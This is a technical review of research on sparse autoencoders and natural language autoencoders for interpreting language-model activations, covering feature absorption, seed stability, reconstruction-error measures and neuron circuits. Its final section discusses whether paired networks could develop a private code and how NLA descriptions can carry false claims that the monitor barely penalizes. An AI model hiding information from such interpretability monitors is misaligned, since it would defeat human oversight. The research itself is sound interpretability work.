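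Leask and colleagues also tested whether the latents in a large dictionary have simpler parts. They trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It had to rebuild each direction from a set of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time. A latent for Albert Einstein was broken down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. (The last of these resembles absorption, since the Einstein latent seems to include information about the first letter.)

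The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance of the directions. The four best-fitting of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%, so the parts are not arbitrary. GPT-4o-mini also picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time when it saw only descriptions of the parts, compared with 20% for guessing. But the other 45% of the variance is unexplained, so "Einstein" may be partly a combination of broader features and partly a feature of its own. The experiment can't show whether the network uses the unexplained part.

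### More latents than values

A stronger case for the training explanation comes from a feature with only two possible values. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model has to keep track of the two names and their order, which is binary because the repeated name comes either first or second.

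Makelov and colleagues first used labels to build a dictionary with a direction for each name and each order. This supervised dictionary reproduced the model's activations on the task well and allowed precise edits to the model's behaviour. Autoencoders trained on the same task tended to use many more than two latents for binary features, and the extra latents had no clear interpretation. They call this over-splitting and reproduced it in simple artificial data.

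The extra latents might track something the researchers had no labels for, so they also ran a test that doesn't depend on interpretation. They searched for a few latents to add or remove so that an activation would match the one for a prompt with a different name or order. Autoencoders did worse than the supervised dictionary on this test too, so the extra latents didn't provide better control over the features the task depends on.

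### Does a second training run find the same latents?

Training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. They found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models.

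This agreement is much lower than the 94% that Leask and colleagues found between dictionaries of the same size. The training method may partly explain the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activation, which the GPT-2 experiments used. The model was also larger, and the two studies may have counted matches differently.

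If a latent appears in only one run, the layer's activations can't be enough to determine it, but it may still describe something real. For example, four latents can represent a ring of months exactly if they point in opposite directions along two perpendicular axes. Any pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane works equally well, so two runs could learn pairs 45° apart and represent the same plane with different latents.

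In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this happens. For each latent, they estimated the chance that a similar one would appear in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the layer and predict the next token. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words, but as groups they reflected low-dimensional structures that reappeared in every run. In artificial data, the autoencoders also recovered the right subspace, but the latents within it differed between runs.

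Part of the disagreement is therefore about where to draw the boundaries. An explanation of an unstable latent might describe its activations well, even though the latent's boundary would fall elsewhere in another training run.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another check is to look for latents in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They explained 100 latents from each autoencoder and tested the explanations with fuzzing.

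The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, and for the largest model they overlapped. The gap was wider for small models. Scores fell to about the level of guessing only in a control where each word got a new random input every time it appeared.

An autoencoder can find easily explained latents even in a random network, because the network still gives the same word similar activations each time. For example, it can find a latent for "short", and the explanation "the word 'short'" will predict that latent's activity well. Better explanation scores with larger dictionaries therefore don't show that the finer latents correspond to distinctions the network learned.

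Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between trained and random models in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while most latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Latents that respond to a subject expressed in many different words are therefore better evidence of learning than latents for single words, even if their explanations score the same.

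### Training methods that preserve broad latents

If the penalty causes absorption, changing the training objective should reduce it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes training several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first few latents, the next uses those and some more, and so on. Each has to rebuild the input by itself, so training minimizes the sum of their errors:

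$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the broad latent were silent on "short", this dictionary would reconstruct the word badly. The broad latent therefore has a reason to stay active, even though a larger dictionary has a latent for the word.

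*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that benchmark tests on Gemma-2-2B showed substantially less absorption and splitting than with other designs. It describes the reconstruction as competitive, but another 2026 paper (discussed below) lists poorer reconstruction as a drawback of the method.

Some redundancy remained in a Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 latents. Martin-Linares and Ling trained the dictionary seven times, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's next-token predictions, and ended with a core of 197. They copied the encoder weights of the selected latents into the next round and froze them, so the result doesn't show that independent runs would find the same core.

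*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning each narrow latent to a broader parent and letting it activate only when the parent is active. A latent for "short" under a parent for "starts with S" could then no longer suppress its parent completely, although the parent's activation could still be very weak.

Requiring parent and child latents to activate together doesn't ensure that they are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". A latent for those political words therefore looked like its child. To avoid such pairs, the training objective also makes parent and child reconstruct the input together, which pushes both directions towards the narrower concept. The researchers report that Tree SAEs found many more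 coherent pairs and roughly matched or beat the leading designs on absorption and splitting.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary dictionary but adds a penalty called cross-sample consistency regularization. The penalty pairs each latent with the one whose direction is most similar. For each of the two, it sums the squares of the latent's activations over a batch of inputs and takes the square root, then adds the two results. Pairs with more similar directions get more weight.

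Suppose 25 words in a batch start with S, five of them are "short", and every feature has strength 1. The decoder's directions all have length 1.

| Quantity | "Starts with S" active on all 25 | "Short" fully absorbs the S feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents, added up over the words | 30 | 25 |
| Total activation | 30 | 27.1 |
| Cross-sample penalty | 7.24 | 7.63 |

The usual measures of sparsity favour absorption, while the new penalty favours keeping the broad latent active on all 25 words. But it is lowest between the two, at 7.07, when the "short" latent takes over a third of the S feature. In general, by the researchers' formula, the lowest point is at

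$$\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{r}}$$

where $r$ compares the squared activation of the broad feature on inputs where it appears alone with that of the narrow feature. In the researchers' own dictionaries the median $r$ was about 82, which puts the lowest point at 10%. The penalty should therefore reduce heavy absorption without eliminating it. Jin and colleagues found that absorption was above the level at which the penalty pushes it down in 88.1% of 4,555 affected pairs. They report that the method reduced both splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse.

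These results support the view that the objective causes much of the absorption. They don't show that the resulting hierarchies match those in the network, because a method designed to produce a hierarchy will tend to find one.

### Tests that could separate the two readings

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out what we should see if a fixed set of basic features does exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large set. Under further conditions, they prove that a dictionary of $m$ latents with suitable sparsity recovers feature $i$ whenever

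$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Here the features are ordered from most to least common, $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and $C$ is a constant. Small dictionaries should therefore recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

They tested three predictions on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers (embeddings), using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents:

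- **Latents should persist as dictionaries grow.** About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary.
- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal components, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features, the figure was at most 15%.
- **Large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow latents.** On word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was best in the two largest dictionaries.

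Under the third prediction, a broad latent lost to splitting should eventually return. The researchers found examples of this with words starting with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the next table shows the share of words that activated certain latents.

| Dictionary | Latent | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
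| 2,048 | "ab" | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 0% | 3% | 0% | 78% |

In the dictionary of 2,048, the narrow latents now cover most of three groups, but the "a" latent still covers "ah", which has no narrow latent in the table. Recovery of the broad category improved again in much larger dictionaries, which also had more active latents per input, 128 compared with 32 in the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the temporary drop in recovery disappeared, so the limit on active latents probably caused it.

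This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is worse when fewer latents are active. But they also found that allowing more active latents made the first-letter latents respond to more words that start with other letters. Loosening the limit on active latents may therefore replace one kind of error with another.

The persistence results are good evidence that not every latent keeps splitting as a dictionary grows, but weaker evidence that features are atomic. The theorem doesn't predict the 70% figure. For example, if the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees only a number proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. All the dictionaries came from the same training method, so a bias in that method could also persist across sizes and texts. Finally, a direction can be stable without the network using it.

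Interventions on split latents would test this last point directly. For a broad latent that has split into several narrower ones, the test could go like this:

1. Choose an input that activates one narrow latent. Subtract that latent's contribution from the layer and add the same amount of another latent from the split.
2. Leave everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and run the rest of the network.
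3. Check whether the predictions move towards those the network makes on inputs that normally activate the second latent.
4. For comparison, make an equally large change in a random direction.
5. Repeat the test with dictionaries trained from other seeds.

If the network uses the distinction between letters and digits in base64, for example, replacing the letter latent with the digit latent should make another digit less likely to come next. If two latents divide a binary feature arbitrarily, swapping them within the same value should change the predictions very little.

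Absorption complicates the test because replacing the "short" latent with one for another word might change the model's answer about the first letter, even though the dictionary has a separate latent for that letter. Researchers would first need to remove the shared broad direction from both latents, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short", and then test whether what remains still affects the output.

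## How much of a layer do sparse dictionaries themselves leave out?

A dictionary's latents can cover only part of what a layer represents, even when they are stable, useful and well explained. The rest is the reconstruction error, and its reported size depends on the formula used to measure it.

### Rival definitions of the unexplained share

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. Let $x_n$ be the layer's activations on token $n$, $\hat{x}_n$ the dictionary's reconstruction and $\mu$ the average of all the $x_n$. Then

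$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}$$

This ratio is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always gives the average. In *PSA*, the interpretability researcher Heimersheim prefers this version. He found that SAELens and SAEBench, two widely used code packages for sparse autoencoders, instead compute the ratio for each token and then average the ratios. A third version computes it for each entry of the list and averages over entries.

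Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. For 800 of them, the squared distance from the average is 100 and the squared error is 20. For another 199, the squared distance is 20 and the squared error is 12. The last token has a massive activation, with a squared distance of 100,000.

| Tokens included | FVU, all tokens pooled | FVU, averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All except the massive one | 21.9% | 28.0% |
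| All, with 1% of the massive one missed | 10.5% | 27.9% |
| All, with half of the massive one missed | 37.2% | 28.0% |

One token in a thousand can halve the pooled figure or nearly double it. That token barely affects the per-token average, but the per-token average gives extra weight to tokens near the mean, where this dictionary happens to do badly.

Some calculations also leave out $\mu$ and divide by the mean squared length of $x$. That makes the denominator larger, because

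$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

so the dictionary gets credit for reproducing a constant. Heimersheim made this mistake himself and published the figures before and after correcting it. He had sorted the activations of two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into clusters with k-means and replaced each activation with the average of its cluster.

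| Layer | Clusters | Variance explained, without subtracting $\mu$ | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

In layer 4, the unexplained share without $\mu$ is about 0.70 times the corrected share for both numbers of clusters. By the equation above, the average vector accounts for about 30% of the mean squared length in that layer. In layer 3, it accounts for about 22%.

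### Cluster averages do almost as well

Heimersheim ran the experiment to test whether a good reconstruction shows that a layer's activations really are sums of a few features. Reconstructing activations from cluster averages doesn't require this. The averages amount to a dictionary with exactly one active latent per token, so they can't represent "blue" and "square" separately and add them.

In his first comparison, only autoencoders with more than 100 active latents per token matched the clusters. But he had computed the clusters' score with one definition of explained variance and taken the autoencoders' scores from a site that used another, which distorted the comparison far more than the missing $\mu$ did. With the same definition, the clusters explain 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic autoencoders but less than better designs, which often exceed 90%.

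Heimersheim considers the corrected result evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders, and he warns that the dictionaries in the comparison may be weak. I think the result is still a useful baseline, because a dictionary that explains 80% of a layer's variance may capture little more than the fact that similar tokens have similar activations. The choice of definition matters less when comparing dictionaries, since he found that the pooled and per-token figures were roughly proportional within a layer.

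### What the missing part consists of

If a larger dictionary could always recover more, the reconstruction error would be a matter of cost. Gao and colleagues (2024) found instead that the error shrinks with dictionary size towards a level above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what this remainder contains. They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and about 247,000 activations. (They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, because dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily.)

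Their main step was to predict the error from the activations themselves. They fitted a matrix $B$ that makes $Bx$ as close as possible to the error, and tested it on activations they had kept aside:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{u}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

A missing feature would show up in the linear part. For example, if a dictionary has no latent for months, and the months direction $f$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the other feature directions, the error is $(f \cdot x)f$, which is linear in $x$. The nonlinear part could come from a latent that stays at zero until its feature reaches some threshold. The dictionary then misses weak cases but reproduces strong ones, so no single matrix can map $x$ to the error.

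Uniform shrinkage would also produce a linear error, but it does not fully explain the one found in Gemma. If every reconstruction were 10% too short, the error would be $0.1x$ even with no feature missing. Gemma's reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with $x$, while shrinkage alone would have given a value close to 1.

The matrix accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, which the abstract summarizes as about half. The error's squared length was easier to predict. A weighted sum of the layer's activations accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance, though less in the first and last few layers. The squared length indicates how badly a dictionary will do on a token, but not what it will miss there.

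The two parts also behave differently as dictionaries grow. If every share uses the same weighting, the nonlinear error's share of the layer's variance is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \mathrm{FVU} \times (1 - R^2_{\text{error}})$$

where $R^2_{\text{error}}$ is the share of the error that the matrix predicts. Suppose a small dictionary misses 30% of the variance and the matrix predicts half of that, which leaves 15%. If a larger dictionary misses 20% and the matrix predicts a quarter of it, the nonlinear part is still 15%, and all the improvement came from the linear part. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers they studied, for dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents per token. It held over a wide range of dictionary sizes.

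They take this to mean that larger dictionaries learn missing features but do not reduce the nonlinear error. Their extrapolation also leaves some linear error at very large sizes. In other layers, the nonlinear error did shrink somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were few dictionaries to compare. It also shrank when more latents could be active at once. The floor therefore depends on the layer and the level of sparsity, and I wouldn't treat it as a constant of the network.

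Larger dictionaries mostly make their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a large dictionary's errors well. Researchers can therefore use a small dictionary, which takes less compute to train, to predict which passages a large one will reconstruct badly.

To check whether the nonlinear error contains features that a dictionary could still learn, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of one dictionary's error. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Explanations of the second autoencoder's latents also scored about five percentage points lower. Both differences are in the direction the researchers expected, but they are small, and neither autoencoder explained even half of its part's variance,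 so each part is a mixture of features and noise.

Engels and colleagues also kept the dictionary's directions fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best activations on each token. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from the components feeding into the layer predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of it may reflect computation that dictionaries capture earlier in the network.

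### Does the network use what the dictionary misses?

The size of the missing part alone doesn't determine how much it affects the output. Gurnee (2024) inserted a dictionary's reconstructions into a language model and found that they increased the loss more than random changes of the same size did, according to Engels and colleagues. This suggested that dictionaries leave out something especially important to the network, or add something especially harmful.

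Two follow-ups weaken that conclusion. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, used a different baseline, a random change in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the extra damage disappeared. This is probably because a uniformly random direction has little to do with how the layer's activations normally vary, so later layers may be fairly insensitive to it. Differences between real activations are a fairer comparison because the network does respond to them. Reconstruction errors still do damage, but about as much as ordinary changes of the same size.

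In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced the activations with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would predict, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The nonlinear error, which larger dictionaries fail to reduce, therefore affects the output too.

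This complicates tracing a model's computation through dictionary latents. To match the real model, researchers have to include the reconstruction error as an extra, unexplained term. The error may contain features the dictionary hasn't learned, artefacts of the encoder, or both. Restoring it can help simply because later layers then receive the kind of activations they normally do.

### Why the two shares can't be multiplied

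The share of variance a dictionary explains can't simply be multiplied by the share its explanations account for. If a dictionary explains 80% of a layer's variance, and explanations account for 84% of the variance of an average latent, the explanations don't necessarily cover 67% of the layer, because the two shares have different denominators. The dictionary's share is relative to the variance of the whole layer, while an explanation's is relative to the variance of one latent. Shi and colleagues likewise measure the recovery of each feature relative to that feature's own variance. An average of such scores therefore counts a rare latent as much as one that dominates the layer.

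Suppose the latents' directions are perpendicular and their activations uncorrelated.

| Part of the layer | Share of the layer's variance | Explained by its explanation | Contribution to the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Ten narrow latents, 2% each | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Reconstruction error | 20% | None | 0% |

The average over the eleven latents is 84%, but the explanations together account for only 30% of the layer's variance.

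Real dictionaries add a further complication because their directions overlap. If $s_i$ is the predicted activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, the total error is

$$x - \sum_i s_i d_i = (x - \hat{x}) + \sum_i (c_i - s_i)d_i$$

The mistakes on different latents can cancel or reinforce each other, and they can partly cancel the reconstruction error. The squared length of the total error therefore can't be calculated from separate scores for each latent. The only safe method is to insert all the predictions together and measure the result, as Paulo and Belrose did when they rewrote a layer from its explanations.

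### Going back to neurons

A layer's neurons reproduce its activations exactly, so they have no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because they believed a network spreads each computation over too many neurons to follow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenged this belief with a test of subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and a lower one after "The parent".

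They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that keeps this preference intact:

1. For each unit, multiply the difference in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the preference.
2. Keep the units with the highest scores.
3. Replace the activations of all the others with their means, and measure how much of the preference survives.
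4. Ablate the circuit instead, and check that the preference disappears.

Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), where the network has already mixed the neurons' activations together. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of latents, but a more accurate way of estimating effects in step 1 removed the difference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

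Arora and colleagues let the latent circuits include the reconstruction error as a unit if its estimated effect was large enough. A neuron circuit has the advantage of needing no such unit, but a list of 200 neurons doesn't show what any of them responds to. Short explanations of neurons usually miss most of their activity, so choosing neurons removes the unexplained term from the circuit but leaves a large residual in each unit. The grammar test also involves a single distinction in simple sentences. The researchers did find small groups of neurons for the steps of a harder task, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and changed the model's answers by steering those neurons.

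Neurons look much worse when the goal is to summarize a whole layer with a few of them. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older image classifier. Principal components are perpendicular directions, each chosen in turn to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. In the network's first fully connected layer, 42 components captured 80% of the variance, while capturing the same share took 2,782 neurons.

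By construction, no set of 42 directions captures more variance than the top 42 principal components, so their advantage over neurons was expected. The size of the gap shows how widely this layer spreads its main patterns over neurons. In most layers, removing the leading components damaged accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance, but it also removed more variance.

Dey and colleagues also tested whether people could interpret the two kinds of unit. They ordered images along each component or neuron and asked 22 participants to tell the ordered display from a shuffled one. On average, participants did better with components. This shows that they could see a gradual change, but not that they could describe it well enough to predict an activation.

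These findings are compatible with those from Llama, even leaving aside that the networks differ. Arora and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on one task, while Dey and colleagues ranked them by their variance across all kinds of images. A few hundred neurons can carry a grammatical distinction even if it takes thousands to reproduce most of the layer.

### Rebuilding the layer from text

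A more recent method removes the separate steps of learning latents and then explaining them. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, an English description takes the place of the learned dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the contrast with sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

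- The **verbalizer** receives a layer's activations on one token and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
- The **reconstructor** reads only that description and produces a list of activations.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error. This error measures everything the text fails to convey in a single number, without combining scores for thousands of latents. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$. That fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on summaries of the preceding text, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so the final descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variance.

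These figures aren't directly comparable with those for sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation vector to length 1, so massive activations can't dominate and the text doesn't have to convey how long the original vector was. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that if the reconstruction is rescaled too, the training reward depends only on the angle between the two vectors. For vectors of length 1,

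$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

If the average vector accounts for 30% of the squared length, as in layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a reconstruction that explains 70% of the variance is typically off by about 26 degrees.

An NLA's description covers all of a layer's activity on a single token, and the NLA needs that activity as input to generate it. The phrase "days of the week" instead describes one neuron on every possible input, so a reader can use it to predict new activations.

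Two networks trained together could develop a private code, so a good reconstruction might not depend on what the description appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers also changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and used the resulting difference in activations to steer the model. The poem changed accordingly about half the time.

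It is harder to rule out that a verbalizer helps the reconstructor by quoting the text the model has just read, which reveals little about what the model has done with it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The paper doesn't consider this a major problem at present, because the quoting version did no worse on most tests of whether descriptions contain useful information. Still, a large share of the variance explained can come from knowing the input.

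False claims are a more serious limitation. Descriptions often name people, sources or quotations that don't appear in the text, though these are usually related to its subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, while the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

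*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) helps explain why. Replacing a description with that of a different activation increased the reconstruction's error by 23.86 degrees. Changing one claim in the right description to a plausible falsehood increased it by only 0.06 degrees. The false claim did move the reconstruction, but almost at right angles to the error that was already there. If a reconstruction is off by 26 degrees and an edit moves it by 2 degrees at right angles to that error, the new error is about

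$$\sqrt{26^2 + 2^2} \approx 26.08 \text{ degrees}$$

so the training objective barely penalizes the falsehood. A description can be specific enough to pick out its activation from many others and still be wrong about a detail that matters to the reader.

Higher variance explained doesn't guarantee a more useful description either. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions revealed, though the models also differ in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their general themes, giving more weight to claims that recur on neighbouring tokens, and confirming important claims by other methods.
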